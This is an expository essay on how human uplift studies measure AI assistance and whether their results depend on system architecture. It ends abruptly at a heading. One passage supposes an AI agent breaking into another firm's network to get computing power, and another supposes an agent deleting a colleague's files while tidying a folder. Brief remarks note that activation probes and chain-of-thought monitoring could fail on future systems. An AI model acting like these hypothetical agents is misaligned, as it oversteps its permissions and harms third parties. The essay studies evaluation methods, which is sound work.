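# Does the measurement of human uplift depend on the AI system's architecture?

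## What a human uplift study measures

A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The difference is the uplift. Researchers have run such studies in fields including programming, medicine, legal work and customer service. In debates about AI safety, the examples mostly concern weapons, and the worry is that a chatbot might let someone with little training do something dangerous that they could not have done with a search engine alone.

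Most tests of AI don involve human users. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and a model with a high score can still give a user no uplift. The user may never manage to get the right answer out of the model, or may easily get an answer they could have found online in ten minutes.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that access to AI does not improve people's performance. Organizations also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, count any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute associates it with bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement from one model version to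 the next. RAND's broad sense is the useful one here, provided it also covers cases where performance stays the same or gets worse.

### How a study runs

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested whether the company's GPT-4 model gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.)

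OpenAI began by recruiting 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The choice of participants matters because the result holds for people like them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, set a maximum level of education for each field so that every participant would count as a non-expert. It also set a minimum for every field except the nuclear one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI was less strict, and its students turned out to be more experienced than it had expected.

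The researchers then randomly split each group in half. One half, called the control arm, could use only the internet, while the other could also use GPT-4. Participants in both halves were trained to get good answers from a language model and to spot bad ones. Those with GPT-4 didn't have to use it, and a few never did. Control participants faced disqualification for using any generative AI. A proctor sat in the room with the experts and watched their screens.

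A study's endpoint is the outcome it scores. OpenAI's study had several, including accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10. Outside specialists marked each response against a prepared rubric without knowing which arm it came from. This blinding stops graders who expect AI to help from marking the AI arm generously, but it does not control for length. Responses from the GPT-4 arm tended to be longer, and OpenAI could not tell whether their higher marks for completeness reflected better knowledge or just more writing.

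The last step is to subtract one arm's average from the other's. Some studies vary the design. Gupta and colleagues had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second, another plan only without it, and a third use it from the start. This let them separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Still, Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and 15 were randomised trials with at least an AI arm and a control arm. The median study had 110 participants.

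### Why the difference counts as an effect

Statisticians use the idea of potential outcomes to explain what randomisation does. A student's potential outcomes are the score she would get with the AI system and the score she would get without it. The effect of access on her is the first score minus the second. Nobody can observe both, because if she does the task without AI and then again with it, she has already practised by the second attempt.

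A study can estimate the average effect over many people. Assigning participants by coin toss should make the two arms alike on average in everything except access, including talent and motivation. If participants chose their own arm, the keener ones, or those already good with computers, might all pick the AI system, and they would probably have done better anyway. With random assignment, the control arm's average can stand in for how the AI arm would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. In symbols, if Y(1) is a person's result with access and Y(0) the result without it, the study estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) by subtracting the control arm's mean result from the AI arm's.

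Random assignment makes the two arms alike only on average. With few participants, one arm can end up with the stronger people by luck, and only larger numbers make a big imbalance unlikely. The inference also requires that everyone in the AI arm gets the same system, that nobody in the control arm has access to one, and that "without AI" has a definite meaning. Paskov and colleagues report that experimenters struggle to meet these conditions because developers update their models during studies and AI tools are now part of everyday work.

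The estimate measures the effect of being offered the AI system, so it counts people who ignored the offer. It is also relative to what the control arm had. Giving the control arm a better search engine shrinks the uplift even when the AI system stays the same.

### Difference and ratio

In an invented example, a study assigns 60 people to do a task with the AI system and 60 to do it without. Twelve people finish with the system (20 per cent), compared with six without it (10 per cent). Researchers can report this as a difference of 10 percentage points or as a ratio of 2.

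A large ratio can accompany a small difference when few people succeed without AI. If 1 person in 1,000 completes a much harder task without AI and 2 in 1,000 complete it with AI, the ratio is still 2, but the difference falls to a tenth of a percentage point. If 10,000 people attempted each task, access to AI would add 1,000 successes on the first study's task and 10 on the harder one. On an easy task where AI raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the difference is 10 points, as in the first study, but the ratio is only 1.2.

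Nearly everyone usually fails at dangerous tasks, so it matters a lot whether a study reports uplift as a ratio or a difference. If AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it doubles the chance of success, which sounds alarming, but adds only a tenth of a percentage point, which sounds trivial. Neither figure is enough without the control group's success rate, and even then somebody has to decide how bad one more success would be. Ten more people who can start an epidemic would be a catastrophe, though the same increase would be harmless for a task like baking.

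Ratios are also unstable when success rates are low. If 3 of 60 participants succeed with AI and 1 of 60 succeeds without it, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 3.3 percentage points. If that one control participant had failed, the ratio would be undefined, while the difference would have risen only to 5 points.

The results also depend partly on chance. For the first example, with 12 and 6 successes, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points for the difference, and from about 0.8 to 5 for the ratio. The study is therefore compatible with no effect or a very large one. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a standard form for stating such results, and this one would read roughly as follows: among these participants, on this task, over one afternoon, access to the AI system changed the share who finished by an estimated 10 points (−3 to 23) compared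 with ordinary internet access, and any wider claim needs more evidence.

A study would need about 200 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 20 per cent at the conventional level of significance. That is far more than the median study has. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a stricter threshold for new claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to keep false positives out of a young field. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access made no difference.) OpenAI argues that when the question is whether a model is dangerous, a false negative may do much more harm than a false positive. OpenAI seems right about safety decisions, because a small study that finds no significant effect gives little reassurance, and a stricter threshold means it gives even less.

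### From classroom exercise to risk threshold

The early biology studies developed the method quickly, but their results settled little. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, describe a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without a scientific background spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They concluded that such models would make very dangerous agents widely accessible, but the exercise had no control arm, so it could not show what the students would have found in an hour with a search engine. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added a control group in a RAND report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three spent up to seven weeks writing attack plans, four with the internet alone and eight with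 one of two language models as well, and experts rated how workable each plan was on a 9-point scale. Plans made with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, which was not a detectable difference (p = 0.64). OpenAI's trial followed within days and found gains in accuracy of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither was statistically significant after a correction for running many tests at once, though OpenAI acknowledged that overall accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. The two gains are weak evidence about the effect of expertise, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the students had the ordinary one. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, because they had scored plans and information, not anyone's ability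 to make a weapon. The models in these studies are also long out of date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to newer ones substantially raised novices' scores on computer-based biology tasks, and Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue for the claim in the title of another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

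Meanwhile, AI companies had written uplift into their safety frameworks, which name a level of capability and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" level for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's April 2025 version, which a model reaches if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that by June of that year company executives were telling reporters they expected some of their next models to reach that level. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set its threshold at a model able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that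 could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

All of these phrases compare people with AI to people without it, which is what an uplift study measures, but none of them gives a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework for promising to measure "material uplift" in controlled trials without specifying how much is material. The phrases also leave open whether to use a difference or a ratio. Gupta and colleagues tried to define material uplift by requiring that an increase be both statistically significant and of meaningful size, with the criteria fixed in advance. By those criteria, the model they studied gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. OpenAI's 2021 baseline creates another problem. A control group with today's internet is likely to come across AI-written help that did not exist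 in 2021, so the measured gap will tend to understate the one the threshold describes.

Governments have been slower to address uplift specifically. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which call for public reporting of safety evaluations. A developer could offer an uplift study as one kind of evidence under such laws.

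### Why ask about architecture

Some people who doubt that today's language models will lead to dangerous AI may still think that a later, quite different kind of system could. For them, a practical question is which current safety research would still be useful if the design changed. Much of it deals with the particulars of present models, and nobody knows how much of that would apply to a different system.

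The uplift study is an obvious candidate for a measurement that doesn't depend on architecture, because the experimenter marks what people produce and never examines the system that helped them. The reasoning about potential outcomes would be the same if the help came from a language model, some future machine or a librarian. *Principles and Guidelines* describes its advice as "methodological rather than system-specific", intended for trials of any AI system. It also acknowledges that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI work together in ways its framework cannot anticipate. The RAND trial gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. One of its two language models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a language model. Such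 a score reflects the model's safeguards and its users' abilities as well as the model's knowledge, and a new design could change how people use a system even if the test stayed the same. The answer also depends a lot on whether "architecture" means only how the model computes or the whole system that people use.

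## What "architecture" and "independent" can mean

### Three senses of architecture

In its narrowest sense, "architecture" means the network's design, or how the model computes, which users don't see when they type a question. Most of today's chatbots are transformers, neural networks that produce text piece by piece, weighing the earlier text to choose what comes next. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that "transformer" names only a family of designs, and that "architecture" can also mean the full specification of one model's operations and how they connect.

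People also use "architecture" loosely to mean the training method. Developers can train the same network design to answer immediately or to reason at length first, and the version that reasons will be slower and usually better at hard problems. Training also affects which requests a model refuses. Sun and colleagues class fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as a process rather than a component, but the parameters it changes (the numbers a model learns in training) are part of the model.

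The broadest sense of "architecture" covers the whole AI system. Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them to any other parts, such as a memory store, a planning module or tools. By this definition, a database that the model searches while answering is part of the system, not the model. The system also includes how far the developer lets the model act without asking the user.

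Nobody can run an uplift study on a model alone, because people need an interface to use it. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described giving participants a model together with its standing instructions, safety filters, plugins and tools. One of them was planning a cybersecurity experiment around public models that could run code and install software. The same models later began refusing far more requests, apparently after an update. This was a failure of intervention fidelity, the requirement that participants receive the same AI system the study set out to test. Such an update can happen without any change to the network design.

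Much of what users have noticed changing in AI in recent years, including long reasoning, memory and the ability to use a computer, came from training and from parts of the system outside the model. People who imagine a radically new kind of AI often think instead of a new network design. The distinction between model and system may also not last. Sun and colleagues think all the important current AI systems have a distinct part that could be called the model, but they allow that a system might not.

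### Four claims of independence

"Independent of architecture" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a school gives half its pupils a private tutor and compares their exam marks with the other half's. Calling this trial "independent of the tutor" could mean any of four things, each with a counterpart for AI.

1. **The procedure uses no knowledge of internals.** The school can mark the exams without knowing how the tutor thinks.
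2. **Researchers can run the study on any system.** The school could repeat the trial with any tutor, though one who shared no language with the pupils would be a problem.
3. **Equal scores mean the same thing for different systems.** If two tutors each raise marks by ten points, their pupils have gained equally. This would be false if one tutor taught algebra and the other wrote the pupils' coursework.
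4. **A result for one system holds for the next.** This year's ten-point gain tells the school what next year's tutor will achieve.

One can accept claim 1 and reject the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes close to asserting claims 1 and 2 by offering its advice for trials of any AI system, but it is less confident about claims 3 and 4. It warns that a measure valid in one arm of a trial may not be equivalent in the other, and that researchers have to test for this. It also warns against generalising to future models, or from a single model such as GPT-4 to "AI assistance" in general.

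Claims 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. A good thermometer satisfies claim 3 because 20 degrees means the same in the kitchen as in the garden, but we don't expect the kitchen's temperature to predict the garden's. If only claim 4 fails, researchers can repeat the study on the new system, though this is expensive because every repeat needs new participants. If claim 3 fails, the old and new results can't be compared even after the study is repeated.

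The answer can also depend on what "architecture" means. Claim 4 might hold when a developer swaps one network design for another that behaves almost identically, but fail when the developer adds a memory to the system.

### The uplift formula

Written out with everything its two averages depend on, the measured uplift is:

Uplift = E[Y | S, I, P, M, T] − E[Y | C, P, T]

E is an average, Y is the endpoint, and the vertical bar means "when the study is set up with". The table lists the other terms. Sun and colleagues count the interface as part of the system, but it has its own term here because an experimenter can change it without changing anything else.

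| Term | Meaning | Can it move when internals change? |
|---|---|---|
| S | The AI system participants receive | Yes, by definition |
| I | The interface: what they see and operate | Yes, if the new system needs or allows a different one |
| P | The participants, with their elicitation skill (getting good work out of a system and judging what it returns) | The people can stay the same, but their skill may not carry over |
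| M | The interaction mode: how person and system divide the work | Yes, if the new system can do more of the work alone |
| T | The task and its time limit | Not unless the experimenter changes it |
| C | What the control arm has instead | Not directly, though new AI can find its way into ordinary search engines |

No term refers to the system's internals, such as its network design or number of parameters. S is only a label for whichever system the participants received, so an experimenter could write "system 7" and finish the analysis. This is claim 1 in symbols. The values of several terms can still change when the internals do.

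Suppose 10 per cent of the control arm finish a task, and 20 per cent finish with system A through a chat window. System B gives the same result in the same window, so both systems have an uplift of 10 percentage points. But B can also attempt the whole task by itself, and 35 per cent of participants finish when they delegate to it, which is an uplift of 25 points. Both figures for B are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the report also gives the interface and the interaction mode.

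The effect of interaction mode is hard to isolate because participants often choose their mode after random assignment. If researchers compare those who delegated with those who only asked questions, they lose the benefit of randomisation. They can avoid this by imposing a mode on everyone, or by letting people choose and reporting the uplift for the resulting mixture of modes. A new system will probably change that mixture even if the instructions stay the same.

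*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features disabled, so that researchers don't attribute the benefits of a better interface to the AI. This is straightforward for a writing tool with a chat panel, but harder for an agent that works alone for an hour and returns a finished file, because little of its interface would remain with the AI switched off.

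If researchers test two systems in one trial with a shared control arm, the control term cancels, and the difference between the two uplifts is the difference between the two AI arms. The control term may not cancel when the studies are a year apart, because the control arm's ordinary tools may have changed. One practitioner pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

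### Measurement invariance

Claim 3 requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, the property that equal scores mean the same thing for every group or system measured. *Measurement invariance of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder symptom criteria*, a review of symptom ratings in children, explains it with a weighing scale. Anyone comparing the weights of boys and girls should first make sure that a person's sex doesn't affect the scale's reading.

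An arithmetic test of word problems could fail such a check. Take two children who are equally good at arithmetic, one of whom reads badly. The good reader scores 70, but the bad reader misunderstands some of the questions and scores 55. Equal scores would also mislead, because a bad reader who scored 70 would probably be better at arithmetic than a good reader with the same score.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the condition as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the score, w is the trait that the test should measure, v is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. For example, children who are equally good at arithmetic should have the same distribution of scores on an arithmetic test, whichever group they belong to.

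For an uplift study, let v be the AI system that helped a participant, or no system at all, and let w be what the researchers want the score to measure, such as the ability to carry out a project. Claim 3 then means exactly that, among people with the same w, the distribution of scores does not depend on v. The claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies w.

#### How an offset gets into the result

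Psychologists distinguish several strengths of invariance. In a simple model, a score equals a + b × w plus noise, where w is the trait, b is how much the score rises with it, and a is a fixed offset. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with exams made for humans, describes a weak form called metric invariance, in which b is the same for every group but a and the noise may differ. Metric invariance isn't enough for comparing averages. For that, *Slider versus Likert scales*, which compares two ways of answering questionnaires, also requires a to be equal.

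Subtracting the control arm removes some of this trouble. If b is equal in both arms, then

measured uplift = b × (average w with AI − average w without) + (a with AI − a without)

A grader who is generous to everyone raises the scores in both arms equally, so the measured uplift doesn't change, but a bias that raises only the AI arm's scores inflates it. This may have happened in OpenAI's trial, where the AI arm's answers were longer, if graders gave marks for length. Suppose system A improves people's work by 1 mark and gains them another half a mark by making them write more, while system B improves the work by 1.5 marks without making it longer. Both systems would have a measured uplift of 1.5 marks, even though B is more helpful.

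Sometimes AI changes what a test measures. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of programming skill. A test taken without AI may pick up syntax, logic and debugging as separate abilities, but with AI these may collapse into a single dimension, whether the person completed the task. The two arms' scores would then be on the same scale but measure different things. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) describes failures of invariance in this way, as differences in a construct's structure or meaning between groups or occasions.

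#### Whether researchers can test for it

Trials outside AI do test for invariance, with mixed results. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* found it across all three arms of a trial of online psychological programmes, so the researchers could compare the arms' scores. In *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample*, a depression questionnaire worked equivalently in the intervention and control groups at 6 and 12 months, but not over time once the analysis included pre-trial scores. *Vibe coding with preservice teachers*, a small pilot without a control arm, gave trainee teachers two questionnaires before and after they programmed with AI. It could not establish full equivalence for either, and warns that participants may have read some items differently the second time.

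These tests examine how answers to many items relate to one another, so they can't be applied to an uplift study that has a single item, such as whether each participant finished. This matters little if finishing is the outcome the researchers care about, because a program either works or doesn't, regardless of who or what helped write it. But if finishing a safe exercise stands in for the ability to do something dangerous, researchers need separate evidence that the exercise predicts performance on the dangerous task equally well for users of each system.

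Many studies have also given human questionnaires to language models, and invariance fails badly there. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Correlations between agreement with a statement and agreement with its opposite ran from −0.69 to −0.82 for people but from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Uplift studies avoid this problem because they score people. But when a participant delegates the whole task to the system, the graders are scoring the system's work, and some of the problem may return.

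*GYROval* notes that some researchers who compare cultures reject strict invariance as too restrictive a requirement, including the creator of a widely used index of values that does not meet it across countries. Uplift researchers can probably tolerate a small failure if they know its direction. For example, a safety team that knows its rubric scores wordy systems too high can at least treat a high score for such a system as an upper estimate.

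### Four imagined comparisons

#### Identical replies from different network designs

Two systems could have different network designs but the same interface, the same response timing, and the same probability of giving each possible reply to anything a user sends. Their true uplift would then have to be equal, because no difference between the systems would reach the participants. Two actual studies might still get different numbers by chance.

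Participants' expectations could make the two groups' results differ if the researchers told one group that it had a revolutionary new kind of AI. Paskov and colleagues report that experimenters usually can't hide from participants whether they have AI. But experimenters could easily hide which of these two designs a participant was using.

All four claims hold in this case, but developers usually change a network design to make the system faster, cheaper or more capable. Even a difference in cost alone could matter outside the study. If one design needs a data centre and the other runs on a laptop, everyone with access gets the same uplift, but far more people could have access to the second.

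#### The same replies, ten times slower

Suppose one system gives the same replies as the other but takes ten times as long. If the test had no time limit, the two would get the same standalone score (how well a system does the task with no human user), but their uplift might differ a lot.

Suppose a participant has an hour and spends one minute reading each reply and writing the next message. If replies take 6 seconds, she gets through about 54 exchanges, and if they take 60 seconds, she gets through 30. The difference may not hurt her much. But if the faster system takes 3 minutes and the slower one takes 30, she gets 15 exchanges with the first and one with the second. Over a month-long project the delay might matter less, because she could do other work while waiting. She might also ask several questions at once, or delegate more, so that M changes as well as S. Finding out how much waiting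 bothers real users would require measuring it.

Claims 1 and 2 still hold. Whether claim 3 holds depends on w. If w is what a person can achieve in an hour, the slow system helps less, and its lower score is accurate. If the researchers want the score to reflect how much dangerous knowledge a system can pass on, the slow system's score is too low. Training a model to reason at length can cause this kind of delay without any change to the network design.

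#### Equal standalone scores, different memory

Two systems could do equally well on a set of separate test questions even though one remembers its user's project from week to week and the other starts afresh each day. They might give the same uplift in a study lasting one afternoon. In a six-week study, users of the system without memory would have to keep explaining what they had already tried, and they would probably fall behind. Neither equal standalone scores nor equal uplift on a short task guarantees equal uplift on a long one. A result for the system without memory would be a poor guide to a successor that has it, so claim 4 fails even if both use the same model.

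Memory also makes the study harder to run. After three weeks of use, each participant has a slightly different system, which statisticians call multiple versions of a treatment. The problem is worse if the system learns from all its users together, because one participant's discovery could then improve the advice another receives, and the usual analysis assumes that participants don't affect each other's results. The developer might store these memories in a database or in the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues would classify the database as outside the model and the parameters as inside it, but a participant might never notice the difference.

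#### A model that takes no questions

The last system takes a technical specification and returns candidate protein designs. It cannot process questions in ordinary language. Researchers who want to run the usual novice study on it have three options, none entirely satisfactory.

Researchers could give the tool to novices as it is. Most would make no progress, and the uplift would be close to zero. That is a fair result for novices working alone with the tool, but it is little evidence of what anyone else could do with it. *Principles and Guidelines* lists a related problem, in which a study finds no effect because the tool's abilities don't fit the task.

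They could recruit specialists instead. This changes P. It probably changes T and C too, because a task hard enough to be informative for specialists would defeat novices, and specialists in the control arm would expect to use their usual design software. A 10-point uplift in that study would be barely comparable to a 10-point uplift in a novice study of a chatbot.

Or they could connect the model to a chatbot that translates a novice's request into a specification and explains the model's output. The novice study then works much as before, but it measures the combined system. Low uplift could be due to the chatbot's translation, and a better chatbot next year could raise it without any change to the protein model.

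Claim 1 holds under all three options because researchers need to know what the tool accepts and returns, but not how it computes. Claim 2 holds only in the weak sense that some study is always possible. Researchers may be unable to repeat the study they ran on the last system with the new one, and then claim 3 is doubtful too.

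## The argument that uplift can be measured without knowing how the system works

### The premises

Researchers usually defend uplift studies by contrasting them with benchmarks. Paskov and colleagues, for example, object that most evaluations compare AI systems with each other and often fail to measure how the systems affect users. This defence concerns people, but it is easy to build an argument about architecture out of it. Reconstructed, the argument has three premises:

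1. What matters about an AI system is what people can accomplish with it.
2. Researchers can score what people accomplish from the outside, without examining the system.
3. If researchers assign access at random, any difference in scores beyond chance is due to access, whatever the mechanism.

The first premise is a judgement about what matters. Someone who fears that a chatbot will help an amateur make a weapon has no reason to care whether the chatbot is a transformer. The second premise seems obviously true of many tasks. For example, a grader who wants to know whether a program runs needs only the program and a computer. The third premise is the reasoning about potential outcomes.

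Drug trials rely on the same reasoning. Doctors can learn that a pill lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how, because the evidence comes from comparing patients randomly assigned to take the pill with those assigned not to. The same trial design can test a later drug that works through a different pathway.

Two of the four claims of independence follow, or nearly follow, from these premises. The procedure uses no knowledge of internals, because neither the marking nor the subtraction requires any. Researchers can also run some version of the study on any system people can use. But the premises don't establish that equal scores mean the same thing for different systems. That would also require "access to AI" to be the same treatment each time. This is nearly true of pills in a drug trial, where everyone in the treatment arm takes the same dose of the same molecule, but it is much less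 obvious for AI.

Even before that, the second and third premises need some care. The value of scoring from the outside depends on choosing the right things to score. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a misuse study can practically cover only a few routes to the harm, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Another worried that the practice environments in a cybersecurity study might be too unlike real networks for the measured uplift to mean much. The people safety researchers worry about most, such as would-be attackers, can't be recruited, so students and professionals stand in for them.

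Most of these problems would be equally bad for any kind of AI, so they are reasons to doubt the results but don't suggest that the measurement depends on the system's architecture. The choice of routes is a partial exception, because researchers will pick the steps where they expect today's systems to help, and a new kind of system might help with a step that nobody thought to include.

The third premise is safe, but "access" includes participants' expectations of AI as well as the system's answers. Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between removing these expectations as a distortion and keeping them as part of how people really use AI. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would probably want to keep them, while a researcher comparing two systems would want to remove them, because otherwise the more famous system's fame would increase its measured uplift.

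Some other safety methods do depend on a system's design. One family of methods reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For example, researchers might train a simple classifier to recognise the pattern of activations that accompanies a false statement. They would have to retrain it for another network, whose activations mean different things, and they couldn't use it on a system without comparable activations. Another method has people or programs check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This works only if the model reasons in words that people can follow and those words reflect what actually produces the answer. The method would fail on a successor that reasoned in long strings of numbers, but researchers could still run an uplift study on it. However, methods that look inside a system might reveal that it is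 withholding an ability, while an uplift study can measure only the help that participants actually got.

### When "access to AI" is several treatments

Statisticians have studied medical treatments that come in more than one version. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) examines an assumption that researchers often leave unstated, that a treatment has only one version or that all its versions have the same effect. This is one part of what the statistician Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. The other part is that participants don't affect each other's results.

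Their main example is surgery. If a hospital has three surgeons, each patient has three potential outcomes under surgery, written Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3), where the first number means that the patient has the operation and the second identifies the surgeon. If the three outcomes are equal for every patient, it doesn't matter who operates, and all three can be written as Y(1). VanderWeele and Hernan point out that this can be true for only some kinds of outcome. The three surgeons might be equally good at keeping patients alive but leave very different scars.

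Many treatments outside surgery also have versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a tutorial on causal inference, gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start will continue for three months, others will stop sooner, and some will supplement with other milk. The baby's weight at three months may depend on which of these happens, so "starting breastfeeding" doesn't define a single effect. "Getting access to an AI system" is at least as imprecise. One participant might ask it two questions and give up, another might spend the whole afternoon arguing with it, and a third might paste in the instructions and submit whatever it returns.

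#### Splitting the treatment up

One remedy is to count each version as a separate treatment. Researchers would then measure the effect of surgery by surgeon 2, or of one particular model in one chat window with its tools switched off. But VanderWeele and Hernan point out that each version gets fewer participants, which makes its effect harder to estimate, and that researchers may not know which version each person received.

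Uplift studies have both problems. Dividing the median study's 110 participants among four versions and a control arm would leave 22 in each group. Researchers may also miss an update to the model, and Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If an update reaches only some participants, the people in the AI arm no longer receive the same treatment, which puts the comparison in doubt. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison may still be sound, but the study measures the effect of having a changing system over that period.

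#### Accepting the mixture

The other remedy is to accept the mixture and interpret the result as an average. A patient who can't choose her surgeon may reasonably want to know how surgery turns out on average across surgeons. A health service has a similar reason to care about the average, because its best surgeon can't do every operation.

VanderWeele and Hernan prove that in this situation the ordinary subtraction still estimates something definite. With 1 for treatment and 0 for control, it estimates

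E[Y(1, K¹)] − E[Y(0, K⁰)]

Here K¹ is whichever version of the treatment a person would receive if assigned to treatment, and K⁰ is whichever version of the control condition she would receive if assigned to control. The trial compares what would happen if everyone were assigned to treatment with what would happen if everyone were assigned to control. The researchers don't need to know who got which version.

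Outside a randomised trial, a patient's health plan might affect both whether she has surgery and who operates on her. An analyst who ignored the plan could get the effect of surgery wrong, even if the plan affected her health in no other way. Random assignment removes this problem because nothing about the patient influences which arm she joins.

VanderWeele and Hernan call this the effect of a policy, meaning a treatment together with whatever unknown rule decides who gets which version. The rule can matter as much as the treatment. For example, an AI system might raise the share of people who finish a task by 5 percentage points when used one way and by 30 when used another. If 80 per cent of participants in a study use it the first way and 20 per cent the second, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the uplift is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. In a second study with the proportions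 reversed, the same system's uplift is 25 points. A different system that adds 10 points however people use it would match this one in the first study and show 15 points less uplift in the second.

The control condition can have versions too. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that this makes "treatment is on average better than control" ambiguous, because the best version of the control might be rare. Suppose nine-tenths of a control arm search the web and the rest phone a knowledgeable friend. If 10 per cent of the searchers and 60 per cent of the callers finish the task, the arm's success rate is 15 per cent. An AI arm with a 25 per cent success rate does 10 points better, but giving everyone a knowledgeable friend might have worked far better than giving everyone the AI.

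Participants in the control group who cheat by using a chatbot also create different versions of the control condition. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects this cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, because patients in a control group usually can't get the trial drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can probably find a chatbot.

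So the further premise is usually false of "access to AI" in general. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. If two studies find equal uplift, people gained equally from being offered each system in the way its study offered it. That may be all a government needs to know to decide whether to allow a release, provided the participants used the system roughly as the public would. But to conclude that the two systems are equally helpful, researchers have to give both groups the same interface and way of working, and show that the result isn't peculiar to that arrangement. It would not be surprising if a comparison of two chatbots met these conditions and a comparison of a chatbot with an autonomous agent did not.

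### Harm without a user

An AI system might also do harm without helping anybody. Suppose a company leaves an AI agent in charge of its servers overnight, and the agent breaks into another firm's network to get more computing power. Nobody asked for the break-in, and no employee became better at breaking into networks. Even a carefully run uplift study would therefore miss the harm. The first premise is too strong, because what people can accomplish with a system isn't the only thing that matters about it.

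A defender can reply that uplift studies are only meant to measure assistance. Paskov and colleagues present them as evidence about AI's effects on the people who interact with it, and a method isn't flawed because it misses something it wasn't designed to find.

The reply is right, but it weakens the argument. The first premise is now only that assistance is one of the things that matter, and its share of the danger could depend on how AI is built. For example, people deliberately using AI might cause nine-tenths of the serious harm from one generation of systems, but half the harm from a later generation that acts more independently. Researchers could measure the uplift from each generation equally accurately, but the second measurement would cover much less of the danger. A regulator who looked only at uplift might see no change, or even an improvement, while the total harm increased.

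The boundary between assisted and unassisted harm is also blurry. A person who types one sentence and leaves the system to do the rest is still a user, and the study will count the whole result as uplift. But suppose a person gives an agent a harmless job, such as tidying a shared folder, and the agent deletes a colleague's files along the way. If the endpoint is a tidy folder, the study records a success. Researchers could add an endpoint for damage and score it without knowing how the agent works, but they would have to think of it in advance.

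Measuring harm that an AI system causes without a user requires a different experiment, in which researchers give the system some freedom in a controlled setting and watch what it does. This doesn't necessarily involve looking inside the system either. The objection shows that uplift studies miss this kind of harm, but it gives no reason to think that measuring it requires methods that depend on the network's design.

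### A change of architecture in breast screening

Medical researchers have measured much the same outcomes through a large change in architecture. Radiologists have used computer aids to read mammograms (breast X-rays) since the late 1990s. Engineers largely chose by hand which image features the early programs should use, such as clusters of tiny bright specks. Newer programs use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from many example images which patterns go with cancer. Researchers have judged both kinds by comparing what radiologists find with and without them.

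These studies compare human experts who have a computer's help with experts who don't. They aren't quite human uplift studies, because the randomised trials assigned women to different kinds of screening, rather than assigning radiologists to work with or without AI. Their endpoints include sensitivity, which is the share of cancers that the radiologist flags, and specificity, which is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly clears.

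#### The older aids

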